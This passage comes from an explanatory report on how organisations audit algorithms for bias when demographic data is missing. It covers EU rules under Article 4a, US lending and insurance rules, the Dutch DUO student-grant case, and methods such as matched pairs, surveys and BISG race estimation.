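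Condition (d) forbids the employer to share the data with other parties or give them access to it. Condition (e) requires the employer to delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. If the audit finds no bias, the employer must delete the data when the retention period ends. Vendors update their tools, and an employer that tests again the next year may have to collect data on applicants' religion again.

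Under condition (f), the employer must record why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not have been enough. Those reasons go into the processing records that the GDPR already requires organisations to keep, where a regulator can read them after the data have been deleted.

The conditions come almost unchanged from Article 10(5). The main difference is who may use the permission. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would also have lowered the standard of necessity.

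| | Article 10(5), 2024 | Commission proposal, 2025 | Article 4a, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers of high-risk systems | Strictly necessary | Necessary | Strictly necessary |
| Deployers, and providers of other systems and models | No permission | Necessary and proportionate | Strictly necessary, and only for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or cause illegal discrimination |

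Condition (a) determines whether the employer may use data on religion, since it rules out sensitive data where other data would work. The word "strictly" also limits how much of that data the employer may use. If 2,000 applicants are enough to measure the gap, an employer that uses 40,000 will have trouble showing that it strictly needed the other 38,000. It would have the same trouble justifying a column on sexual orientation that it had no plan to analyse.

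Two data protection authorities pressed for the stricter wording: the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), they supported the wider permission in principle. They reasoned that testing puts the people in the test data at some risk, but undetected bias can harm everyone whose data the system later processes. They added that no list of high-risk systems can include every system that might do serious damage.

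The authorities asked for strict necessity throughout and got it. They also wanted examples of lower-risk systems that would justify such testing, and the regulation's preamble now gives one: tools that score applications for public permits or licences. They asked legislators to limit the permission, outside the high-risk category, to biases with "sufficiently serious" effects, but the final text requires only a likely negative impact on fundamental rights. Since non-discrimination is itself a fundamental right, that is probably a lower bar than the authorities had in mind.

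### A permission without a duty

The EDPB and EDPS had also complained that the proposal left companies unsure whether they were only allowed to look for bias or required to. In the final text, Article 4a does not require deployers, or providers of systems outside the high-risk category, to look for it.

Article 10(2) will require providers of high-risk systems to test for bias from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A tool already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of tools for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For its first sixteen months, Article 4a therefore permits tests that the AI Act does not require.

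Much of the legal caution that Andrus and colleagues found therefore remains. A company's lawyer can no longer object that Article 9 rules out the test, but can still advise that the company need not run it and that a bad result would be evidence against the company. Discrimination law, however, gives employers a reason to test. Once a claimant in the EU shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it, which may be difficult without data.

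### What the ban on access means for outside auditors

People have more reason to trust a bias audit if someone other than the company runs it. Condition (d) makes this difficult, and how difficult depends on who counts as another party.

*On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) considers a European software team that sends special category data to overseas researchers who specialise in unbiased AI. The GDPR has a framework for such sharing, in which a controller decides how to use the data and a processor handles them on the controller's instructions. The paper still concludes that the transfer would break the AI Act's condition, then in Article 10(5). *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which turns the conditions into questions for companies, is also strict. It lists external vendors, auditors and cloud providers among the third parties from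 whom a company must keep the data. But it also asks whether service providers involved in testing meet equivalent security standards, which would matter much less if none of them could access the data.

On a more lenient reading, an auditor with a processor's contract might count as part of the company's own operation, because a processor is not a "third party" under the GDPR. However, Article 4a refers to "other parties", and an auditor who acts only on the company's instructions is not very independent. One reason to doubt that legislators intended the strict reading is that it could put a company in breach just for storing its files with a cloud provider.

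The EDPB and the Commission have been working on joint guidelines about how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. *A view from Brussels*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the guidelines will cover bias detection and could be final by the end of 2026. Unless guidelines or a court settle the matter, the cautious course is for the auditor to write the code, the company to run it on its own machines, and the auditor to receive only totals for each group. The auditor then has to trust that the company used the right records.

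Explicit consent may be another way to avoid condition (d), because the permission would then come from the GDPR rather than Article 4a. Article 4a covers only providers and deployers, so outside researchers, journalists and campaign groups cannot rely on it to test a company's tool, although they are the most likely to publish results the company would prefer to keep quiet. They would need volunteers who consent, or another exception such as the one for scientific research.

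### Objections from disability and digital-rights groups

In *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal*, the European Disability Forum (EDF) opposed the change, mainly because the company that wants the data would itself decide whether it needs them, how much to use and whether it has stayed within the limits. The people concerned would not have to agree. Disabled people's data might include recordings of atypical speech, or of someone's face and hands as they sign. EDF fears that companies will use such recordings to improve their products, without consent or payment, while claiming to correct bias.

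How realistic this is depends on what "correction" covers. A small test set can show that speech recognition software fails people with atypical speech. Retraining the software to fix this may take thousands of recordings, and Article 4a covers correction as well as detection. The strict necessity test ought to stop a company from relying on Article 4a when it could have recruited paid volunteers, but only if someone checks whether the company meets the test.

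The EDPB and EDPS expect national data protection authorities to do the checking, since the GDPR applies whatever a system's risk level. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, still sees an oversight gap. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), its joint position with Amnesty International, Access Now and others, points out that most of the AI Act's requirements do not apply to systems outside the high-risk category. Both can be right, because a regulator has the power to inspect a company that relies on Article 4a, but the article does not require the company to tell the regulator that it is doing so.

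The 2024 Act let equality bodies, the public agencies that enforce discrimination law, ask the provider or deployer directly for AI Act documents. They must now request these documents through a market surveillance authority, which mainly has expertise in product compliance. EDF worries that these authorities will delay or filter requests. Equality bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to ask companies directly.

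EDRi also objects to listing pseudonymisation as a safeguard, because AI tools can now re-identify people in detailed records that have no names. Article 4a does not treat pseudonymisation as sufficient, so this criticism applies more strongly to companies that rely on pseudonymisation alone than to the article. More than 80 children's rights, family and mental health organisations and experts had asked legislators to exclude children's data, but the final article does not exclude it.

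None of these groups defends biased systems. EDF would have preferred to strengthen developers' duties rather than widen access to data. But a developer can hardly show that it has removed a bias against disabled people if nobody may record, even briefly, who is disabled.

### American lenders: required to ask, or forbidden to

The US has no general ban like Article 9, and its rules depend on the industry and sometimes on the product. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex and other characteristics. It also generally stops them from asking about race, on the reasoning that loan officers cannot act on what they do not know. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act instead requires lenders to ask mortgage applicants for their race, ethnicity and sex and to report the answers, on the reasoning that nobody can detect discrimination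 without data. Applicants may decline to answer, but if they do so when applying in person, the lender must fill in the answers from their appearance or surname and record that it did so.

Under an exception in Regulation B, a lender may ask about race for a "self-test" if it explains that answering is optional and that it wants to check its own compliance. A self-test must produce information that is not already in the loan files, as when a lender sends in pairs of pretend customers. Ordinary statistical analysis of those files does not qualify, so the exception is of little use for a typical audit.

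The regulation bars asking borrowers their race but does not bar estimating it. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) describes how inferring race from proxies became the practical substitute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, relied on this method in a 2013 case against Ally Bank over car loans and in several similar cases from 2014 to 2016. The ban on asking did not keep race out of these cases, but it meant they used estimates instead of borrowers' own answers. Critics questioned whether such estimates could support actions with such large financial consequences.

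### Hiring tools in New York City

Under Local Law 144, New York City's audit law for hiring tools, auditors may use demographic data that applicants report about themselves, but the city's guidance to employers rules out inferred data. An employer without enough records of its own can use test data if it explains why and says where the data came from.

The auditor must be independent, which excludes anyone who helped build or use the tool or has a financial interest in the employer or vendor. In the EU, giving an independent auditor a table of applicants' race under Article 4a would risk breaking condition (d).

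Local Law 144 sets no ratio that a tool must reach. An employer with a very poor result has to publish it, but this law does not stop the employer from using the tool. Enforcement has been light. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller reported that the city had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

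The law still applies in late 2026, but its race and sex categories come from reports that the EEOC has voted to stop collecting, so the city may have to write its own list.

### Insurers in Colorado and New York State

Insurance regulators expect companies to infer demographic data, a practice that New York City rules out. A 2021 Colorado law, SB21-169, forbids insurers from using outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate. Under a testing rule the state drafted in 2023, a life insurer would estimate each applicant's race from their first name, surname and address, then compare approval rates and premiums by race. If approval rates differed by at least five percentage points and the difference was statistically significant, the insurer would run further tests to find which data caused it. In 2026, Xin and colleagues still described the testing framework as a draft,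 but Colorado's separate rules on how insurers must manage such algorithms are already binding.

In July 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services issued Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, which explains what the department thinks existing law requires. The department expects insurers to look for disproportionate effects on any protected group whose members they can identify from data they have or can reasonably infer by accepted statistical methods. This applies even if an insurer has never asked its customers about race. An insurer that finds such an effect should ask whether the effect has a legitimate explanation and whether a less discriminatory method would work as well. An insurer in New York City may therefore have to estimate its customers' race for the state, although the city forbids it to estimate job applicants' race in a Local Law 144 audit.

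### Federal enforcement in late 2026

Many American organisations run bias audits because of disparate-impact law, under which a practice that treats everyone alike can still be illegal if it has unequal results without a good enough reason. The federal government has largely stopped enforcing this law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give it the lowest possible priority. That September the EEOC told its staff to close the remaining complaints based only on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, and six months later it declared the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional.

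The regulator of national banks also stopped examining their lending for disparate impact in July 2025, and in November the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B. The CFPB's change would reduce liability for unequal results but leave the ban on asking about race in place, so lenders would have less reason to audit and audits would be no easier.

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and neither a president nor the Justice Department can repeal it, so workers can still sue. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let a man who was suing Workday, a maker of hiring software, invite other applicants over 40 to join his claim that its screening tools disadvantaged them. That claim rests on the federal age discrimination law, which also allows workers to bring disparate-impact claims. An employer's audit can therefore still matter in court, even though the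 EEOC now wants such records mainly to look for deliberate preferences, as in its subpoenas to Nike and Harvard.

### Whether a guess is as sensitive as an answer

In the EU, the law generally protects a guess about someone's group as much as their own statement of it. The leading case, C-184/20, concerned a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. A state commission published the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. Readers could often deduce a person's sexual orientation from the partner's name, though nobody had to state it. In August 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Article 9 covers data that reveal a sensitive attribute indirectly, through comparison or deduction.

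An inference about someone can count as special category data even if it is uncertain or wrong. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court held that the ban applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. In 2024 it treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, although a customer might have been buying for someone else. An auditor in the EU who estimates ethnicity from surnames should therefore assume that Article 9 applies just as it would if they asked people directly. Because the estimates would also be special category data, the auditor could not present them as the "other data" that condition (a) prefers.

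It is less clear whether the surnames themselves count as sensitive data. On a literal reading of C-184/20, every staff list could count as data on ethnic origin. Solove (2026) argues in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* that AI has made it almost impossible to decide which data are sensitive. He cites an overview of 327 studies in which researchers inferred attributes such as religion, health and sexual orientation. In another study, researchers used Facebook likes to tell Black users from white users and were right 95% of the time. Treating all data that allow such inferences as sensitive would leave little ordinary data, but ignoring inference would let companies infer what they may not ask.

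American law has no single rule on collecting or inferring sensitive demographic data. Regulation B restricts lenders from asking applicants about traits such as race, but not from inferring them. Colorado's general privacy rules cover "sensitive data inferences" and usually require consent for them, but the state's privacy act exempts financial institutions that are subject to federal privacy law, which include most insurers. Colorado can therefore protect residents from unwanted inferences about their race while drafting a rule that would require life insurers to make such inferences.

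Solove's dilemma is less severe for auditors than for shops or advertisers. A shop may hold purchase records that could be used to infer a customer's religion, even if no one ever does so. An auditor who runs surnames through a model deliberately creates group labels at a known time. The law could protect those labels from the moment they exist without treating every address book as ethnicity data.

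## Auditing with invented, volunteered or official data

An auditor who doesn't want to guess people's demographic groups can test the system on invented people, which exposes people the least. The auditor can also ask real people to volunteer the information, which exposes only those who answer, or have a statistics office that already knows people's backgrounds do the counting, which lets nobody opt out. In general, methods that expose more people can measure more.

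### Matched pairs

In a matched-pair test, the auditor sends a system two applications that are identical except for one sign of group membership, then compares the results. The sign may be a name that is common in one group, or a statement such as "I use a wheelchair". Economists tested human employers this way long before they tested software. In an American experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 fictitious résumés to employers. The employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with typically white names and 6.45% of those with typically Black names.

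Such tests are easier to run on software, because the auditor can submit thousands of applications without wasting a recruiter's time. For *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, Jiafu An, Difang Huang and colleagues (2025) asked five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. They assigned each résumé's race and sex at random, so qualifications were the same on average in every group and only the assigned identity could cause systematic differences in scores. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, but scored Black men lower. If an employer hired everyone above a fixed score, the differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

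Small changes to the test can alter the result. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks added details that a real employer might include, such as a company's name, text from its careers page and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, and the models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models also inferred group membership from subtler signs, such as the college a candidate had attended. The two studies used different models and instructions, and got different results on which race the models favour. An employer therefore can't rely on a published result for "GPT-4o". Its auditor has to test the model version and instructions the employer uses, and test again when either changes.

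Even a well-designed matched-pair test can miss a large disparity among real applicants. The hiring tool in the first section favours people from the north of the city and has no data on their group. An auditor could send it 10,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Both applicants in a pair would have the same address, so the tool would treat them alike and the auditor would find no difference. The impact ratio among real applicants would still be 0.67, because the tool favours northern addresses and most members of group B live in the south.

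Suppose instead that a tool marks down names common in group B, but the applicants from group B are better qualified than the others. The two effects could cancel out and leave equal selection rates. An auditor who knew everyone's group but looked only at selection rates would miss the penalty, while one using matched pairs would find it. Matched pairs are therefore good evidence of what American lawyers call disparate treatment, but poor evidence about disparate impact.

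A name chosen to signal ethnicity can also suggest social class, age or recent migration, so an auditor should use many names for each group. Other attributes, such as sexual orientation, rarely appear on an application. An auditor can invent a candidate who volunteers for a gay rights charity, but most gay applicants' résumés include nothing like that, so the tool may treat them differently from the invented candidate.

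### Synthetic datasets

An auditor could vary the addresses as well as the names, but would then have to decide how many of group B's invented applicants live in the south. Synthetic data are meant to solve this problem. A developer fits a statistical model to real records and uses it to generate artificial ones with similar patterns. The auditor can then run the tool on these records and compare the groups as usual.

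The audit result is only as accurate as the artificial data. In the hiring example, 60% of group B's real applicants live in the south. Suppose the generator puts only 40% of B's artificial applicants there, while getting group A right. The tool would select 84 of B's 240 artificial northerners and 16 of its 160 artificial southerners, a rate of 25%. The impact ratio would rise from 0.67 to 0.83, above the four-fifths rule of thumb, although the tool had not changed. Generators are most likely to get such patterns wrong for small groups, because they have few real records to learn from.

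Synthetic data also don't remove the need for real demographic data. The generator can't learn where members of B live without records that identify them, so someone must already have asked people for their group, linked it from other records or guessed it. If the original records have no group column, the generator can't produce a trustworthy one. Synthetic data are most useful when one organisation holds the sensitive records and wants an outsider to test a tool without seeing them. Even then, the outsider needs evidence that the artificial records reproduce the relationships that matter, and the organisation has to check that the generator hasn't copied some real people's records.

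These limits affect the legal duty in the EU to try other data first. An employer has a much stronger case for needing data on real applicants' religion if it suspects that its tool disadvantages Muslims through their addresses or career histories, not only their names.

### Voluntary surveys and sampling error

LinkedIn invites its members to state their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey. In *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) report that about 6% of US members have done so. They considered this too few for general fairness testing, even with LinkedIn's very large membership.

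Suppose 50,000 people apply for a housing benefit. Of these, 5,000 belong to a minority, and the agency approves 20% of them. If 6% of applicants state their group, the auditor has answers from about 300 members of the minority. The standard error measures how far an estimated rate typically falls from the true one. For 300 answers and for complete data it is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{300}} \approx 0.023 \qquad\qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{5{,}000}} \approx 0.006$$

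The survey's standard error is 2.3 percentage points, against 0.6 with complete data. The 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from 15.5% to 24.5% for the survey and from 18.9% to 21.1% for complete data. An auditor with complete data knows exactly what happened to these 5,000 people, so the 0.6 points reflect uncertainty about how the agency would treat similar applicants in future.

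Comparing groups adds more uncertainty. Suppose the agency approves 25% of majority applicants, 2,700 of whom answer the survey. The auditor estimates a gap of five points, with a margin of error of 4.8 points, so the true gap could be almost nothing or nearly ten points. With complete data, the margin would be 1.2 points. An auditor would usually miss a real gap of three points with the survey but detect it with the full records. For a smaller group of 500 applicants within the minority, the survey supplies only about 30 answers, and the standard error rises to 7.3 points.

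### When the people who answer are different

The calculation above assumes that the people who answer are a random sample of the applicants, but their choice to answer may be related to how the system treated them. Suppose 90 of the 1,000 approved minority applicants answer, and 210 of the 4,000 rejected ones. That is still 300 people, or a 6% response, but the auditor now sees an approval rate of 30%. If members of the majority answer at the same rate whatever their result, the survey shows a 25% approval rate for them, and the minority looks favoured when it is five points behind. Doubling the number of answers with the same mix of respondents would only make the wrong result look more certain.

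LinkedIn's researchers tried to correct for this with propensity scores, which estimate how likely each kind of member is to answer, and so allow more weight for respondents who resemble those who didn't answer. Osoba and colleagues report that the corrected estimates had the right direction, but their size was hard to get right. LinkedIn would also have needed to recalibrate the correction for every AI system it tested. The company instead built an encrypted system that combines the survey answers with estimates from surnames and locations.

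Correcting volunteered data for non-response depends on knowing what makes people answer. An auditor can correct for young people answering more often than older ones, because age is usually on file. It is much harder to correct for people who leave the question blank because they distrust the organisation.

That distrust is one reason consent means less when the organisation has power over the person. An applicant asked about religion on an employer's form can't tell whether leaving the question blank will count against them. The employer can reduce the pressure by asking after it has made its decision, and by having a separate body collect the answers and report only totals. But rejected applicants have little reason to reply, so a survey that leaves people freer to refuse may also give a more biased result. The burden is also uneven, since in the housing example 300 people put their group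 on record so that the auditor can find out how the agency treats 5,000.

### What to report when group data are missing

New York City already makes employers publish the number of people whose demographic group is unknown. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) proposes a longer list of items to report, mainly for audits that also compare ways to reduce a system's bias.

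| The report should state | Otherwise readers may mistake |
|---|---|
| Every bias-reduction method the auditor compared, including near-duplicates | a change in the list of methods for a real effect |
| The rule for choosing between methods, including how much accuracy it can give up and how it breaks ties | a consequence of the rule for a fact about the system |
| Which methods gave identical predictions | a new name for a new result |
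| How much results vary when the auditor reruns the audit with complete group data | ordinary variation for an effect of missing data |
| How many people's groups are known and how many are unknown | an assurance about the data for evidence |
| Whether data are missing at random, and which groups are missing most | an uneven loss for an even one |
| Disparities for combined groups, such as race and sex together | an improvement by race or sex alone for an improvement for everyone |
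| Accuracy for the worst-served group, beside accuracy for everyone | a general decline for harm to one group |
| Which group is worst served, and how often that changes between runs | a shifting result for a stable one |

Tomar drew up the list after running simulated audits on US census survey data. The simulations hid between 20% and 100% of people's race and sex labels and checked whether the audit still recommended the same bias-reduction method. The recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons. But it changed in 53.8% when Tomar kept all the labels and reran the audit with a different random starting point and a fresh sample of records. The audit was therefore unstable even with complete labels, so the changes in the first test can't simply be attributed to missing data.

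Tomar hid the labels only from the methods for reducing bias and kept the full set for measuring disparities, so the results don't show that missing data do little harm. An auditor with a 6% survey doesn't have the full set for either task, and so faces all the sampling error and non-response bias described above. For that auditor, the most important items on the list are how many people's groups are unknown and whether some groups or outcomes are missing more often than others. The second is hard to establish, but an agency can at least compare the approval rates of people who answered and people who didn't, since it knows both. In the housing example, that comparison would show that approved people were overrepresented among those who answered.

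### Paying volunteers for their faces

Answers on a form are not enough to audit some systems. To test face recognition properly, for example, an auditor needs photographs of people whose demographic groups are known. IBM took such photographs from the internet without their subjects' knowledge. Sony's AI research division instead recruited participants, and in November 2025 it published the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories.

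The participants consented to the use of their images and reported their own ancestry, age and pronouns, so nobody had to guess these from a photograph. Sony required the companies that recruited them to pay at least the local minimum wage. Participants can withdraw at any time, and Sony then removes their images from the dataset. Sony has less control over copies that researchers have already downloaded, so a withdrawal is complete only if those researchers also delete their files.

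Sony's researchers found that some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, and traced this partly to their more varied hairstyles. Such findings can help a developer fix a product. But the participants are not a sample of any product's users, so a police force or phone maker can't use FHIBE to measure how often its own system fails for each group. Face images are also very easy to link to a person, so they are the most revealing kind of volunteered data, even with good consent.

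### How Statistics Netherlands supplied the missing column

Official records cover almost everyone, so they avoid the bias that arises when only some people volunteer their data. A Dutch audit used such records to examine a government system without showing the auditor any individual's background.

Students in the Netherlands get a larger grant if they live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 the Education Executive Agency (DUO) gave each such student a score from 0 to 180 for the risk that they had not really moved out. The score used only their type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents scored higher. Staff then chose by hand whom to investigate, usually with a home visit.

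DUO did not record students' origins, so the first evidence of bias came from outside. In 2023 journalists asked lawyers about the students they had defended against DUO. According to Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that DUO then hired to investigate, the lawyers said that 367 of 376 had a migration background. But students who hire a lawyer may differ from the rest, and it was still unknown how many students with a migration background DUO had checked. The consultancy PwC, which the education ministry hired, used migration statistics for postcodes and could not say with certainty whether DUO had treated similar students alike. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) describes the work up to then as relying on surnames and assessments.

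DUO therefore turned to Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, which already held data on where people and their parents were born. DUO sent it students' records, including their citizen service numbers, education, age, risk category and the outcome of any check, according to Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education*. Statistics Netherlands returned only counts of how many students in each of 1,401 groups, such as high-risk students whom DUO had chosen to check, were of Dutch, other European or non-European origin. It rounded the counts to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people. The counts covered more than 300,000 students, and neither DUO nor the auditor learned any individual student's origin.

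Statistics Netherlands still had to create a sensitive table linking each student's origin to DUO's suspicions about them, and the students had no say in it. The arrangement protected them from DUO and the auditor, but it relied on the statistics office remaining independent. The American census cases show that a government can suspend such protections after people have given their answers.

### What the Dutch figures showed

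Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) defines a student as having a non-European migration background if the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe. The fullest results are for 2014.

| Stage in 2014 | Students | Share with a non-European background | Their chance compared with students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% | |
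| Scored as high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% | 2.0 times |
| Chosen for a check | 2,810 | 63.2% | 6.2 times |
| Visited, no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% | 3.0 times |

DUO selected about 3.2% of students with a non-European background for checks, compared with 0.5% of those of Dutch origin. Part of the difference came from the score, which used course, age and distance from parents. In the lowest vocational courses, 63.3% of students had a non-European background, compared with 13.2% at universities. Students who lived close to their parents were also more likely to have a non-European background. Age slightly reduced the difference. A matched-pair test of the score would have found no bias, because two students with the same course, age and distance received the same score regardless of background.

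Most of the disparity arose when staff chose whom to check. Even among students with a high-risk score, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be chosen as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. It suggests that working instructions, such as a rule against visiting student houses, may have contributed, but investigating how the bias arose was outside its remit.

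The 2019 figures show why it was important to audit the whole process. An auditor who tested only the algorithm might have cleared it, because students with a non-European background were slightly less likely than students of Dutch origin to receive a high-risk score (0.9 times as likely). This was partly because DUO had no address for many of their parents and put them in an "unknown" category. But staff still chose these students for checks 3.6 times as often as students of Dutch origin.

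The misuse that DUO found is harder to interpret. In 2014, 86.3% of the 1,240 students it found misusing the grant had a non-European background. Algorithm Audit attributes this largely to excessive checking of that group. Extra checks can explain the high number, but they would not by themselves raise the rate at which checks found misuse. The published counts imply that this rate was about 60% for students with a non-European background and 16% for everyone else. These students may have misused the grant more often, staff may have had stronger grounds for choosing them, or inspectors may have judged them more harshly. The data can't show which explanation is right, because DUO's random sample was too small and Algorithm Audit could not examine bias in the visits themselves. This uncertainty does not affect the threefold disparity in the last row of the table, because DUO found no misuse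 by any of those students.

### What the counts could not do

An auditor who has only counts can't easily pursue a new question. To test whether the rule on student houses caused the disparity, Algorithm Audit would have needed another set of counts from Statistics Netherlands, broken down by type of housing. It also had to accept the office's categories. A student whose grandparents were born in Morocco but whose parents were born in the Netherlands counts as Dutch, so the audit can't measure bias against such students. Nor can an auditor use a register of birthplaces to test for bias by religion or sexual orientation.

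People can also use the counts to guess an individual student's background. For instance, 65.8% of students aged 23 or 24 in the lowest vocational courses had a non-European background, compared with 11.3% of university students aged 19 or 20. Statistics Netherlands published the figures online, so anyone who knows a student's age and course can look up roughly how likely the student is to have such a background. Guesses based on these figures would be wrong for many students, but DUO had no such estimate before the audit.

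*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* tests a method that needs no data on origin. The researchers used software to sort 214,599 of the 2014 students into clusters by education, age and distance, and looked for a cluster with unusually many high-risk scores. In one cluster of 35,042 students, half had high-risk scores, compared with 3% and 19% in the other two. Using the official counts, the researchers estimated that 41% of that cluster had a non-European background, compared with 10% and 17% in the others.

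An auditor could have used the clusters to decide where to look. But the software sorted students by the same three facts that DUO's score was based on, so the clusters were likely to reproduce the score's own rules. Without the official counts, nobody could have known which ethnic groups those rules affected. The method also examined only the score, so it could not detect the greater disparity in the choices staff made.

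### Apology, refunds and damages

The government apologised for indirect discrimination on 1 March 2024, before Statistics Netherlands delivered its official counts on 6 May. The counts added the size of the disparity and the stage at which most of it arose. That October, a Dutch court ruled that evidence from a discriminatory checking process was invalid. In November, the data protection authority found that DUO had violated the GDPR, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*, a summary for privacy professionals.

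The same month, the education minister announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students. According to the Dutch Ministry of Education (2026), the decision covers all fines and demands to repay grants from the years in question. Because the compensation goes to everyone DUO penalised in those years, the agency can pay it without finding out students' backgrounds.

Refunds don't compensate students for other harm, and many have told the government that the penalties damaged their mental health. *Motie van het lid Boomsma* (2026), a motion in the Dutch parliament, puts the planned damages at €2,000 for each student who was fined. In June 2026 a state commission on discrimination and racism advised the government to stop using data-driven profiling in its services, according to Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026).

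## Inferring group membership from names and addresses

Statistics Netherlands counted people by origin for DUO, but American lenders have no statistics office that will do this for their borrowers. Auditors of car loans and similar credit therefore usually rely on BISG, which estimates race from surname and address using American census tables. Language models can now make similar guesses from a name alone, including in countries that publish no such tables.

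### How BISG works

BISG combines two tables from the US Census Bureau. One shows the racial make-up of the people who share each surname, and the other shows how many people of each race live in each small area. In the 2000 census, for example, 73% of people called Smith said they were non-Hispanic white. The latest surname table, released in April 2026, lists the 156,620 surnames that at least 100 people had in the 2020 census. Dasanaike and Imai (2026) calculate in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* that it covers about 90% of the population.

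Suppose a borrower has a surname whose holders are 50% white, 45% Black and 5% Hispanic. The auditor looks up what share of each group's national population lives in the borrower's area. Say the area is home to one in every 100,000 white adults in the country, six in every 100,000 Black adults and two in every 100,000 Hispanic adults. The auditor multiplies each surname percentage by the matching area figure, then divides each product by the sum of all three so that the results add up to 100%.

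| | White | Black | Hispanic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with the surname | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Relative chance of living in the area | 1 | 6 | 2 | |
| Product | 0.50 | 2.70 | 0.10 | 3.30 |
| Estimated probability | 15% | 82% | 3% | 100% |

This calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. For a group *r*, surname *s* and area *g*, it reads:

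$$P(r \mid s, g) = \frac{P(r \mid s) \times P(g \mid r)}{\text{the same product, added up over all groups}}$$

P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of group r that lives in area g.

An analyst can easily use the area's own racial make-up by mistake. At the population shares in the 2020 census, the area in the example would be about 43% Black, 34% white and 22% Hispanic if only those three groups lived there. Multiplying the surname figures by those percentages gives a 52% chance that the borrower is Black, instead of 82%. The result is too low because the surname table already reflects how far white Americans outnumber Black Americans, and the area's percentages count that difference again.

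The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes how the regulator did this. Its software cleaned up each surname and looked it up in a table of surnames. For a double name such as Smith-Jones, it used the first part if the table listed it and otherwise tried the second. It then matched the address to a census block group, a small area, if it could find the exact building, and to a zip code if it could not. The CFPB dropped borrowers whose surname was not in the table or whose address it could not place.

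Many other users keep people with unlisted surnames and estimate their race from the area alone. Both choices affect some groups more than others. In voter files from Florida and North Carolina, Dasanaike and Imai found that 16–18% of Asian voters and 10–12% of Hispanic voters had unlisted surnames, compared with 6–11% of white voters. Dropping these people therefore removes a larger share of Asian and Hispanic borrowers from an audit, while keeping them gives each one the estimate for the whole neighbourhood. Dasanaike and Imai propose estimating the missing figures from similar surnames that the table lists.

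### Where the independence assumption fails

BISG assumes that surname and location are independent within each group. This implies that an Asian American called Kim is no more likely than one called Chen to live in any particular place. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2024) gives a counterexample. Korean surnames are common in Fort Lee, New Jersey, while across the river in Manhattan an Asian resident's surname is much more likely to be Chinese. Many Korean Americans and some white Americans are called Park, so BISG probably underestimates the chance that a Park who lives in Fort Lee is Asian.

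To isolate the effect of this assumption, Greengard and Gelman ran BISG on exact figures for Florida's registered voters, which ruled out errors from census tables that describe a different population. BISG still underestimated the number of Hispanic voters in 88% of counties, and its estimate was at least 25% too low in nearly half of all counties. It underestimated Asian and Pacific Islander voters in 90% of counties. In a separate test, they adjusted the estimates to match known totals, including how many voters in each county had each surname. This cut the average error in Florida from 10% to 4%. The adjustment relies on voter rolls, so it probably suits studies of voters better than audits of borrowers.

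### Adding first names

Surnames are poor at separating some groups. *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023) points out that Black Americans often have similar surnames to white Americans but distinctive first names. Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) therefore adds a third figure, the share of each group that has the first name *f*:

$$P(r \mid f, s, g) \propto P(r \mid s)\,P(g \mid r)\,P(f \mid r)$$

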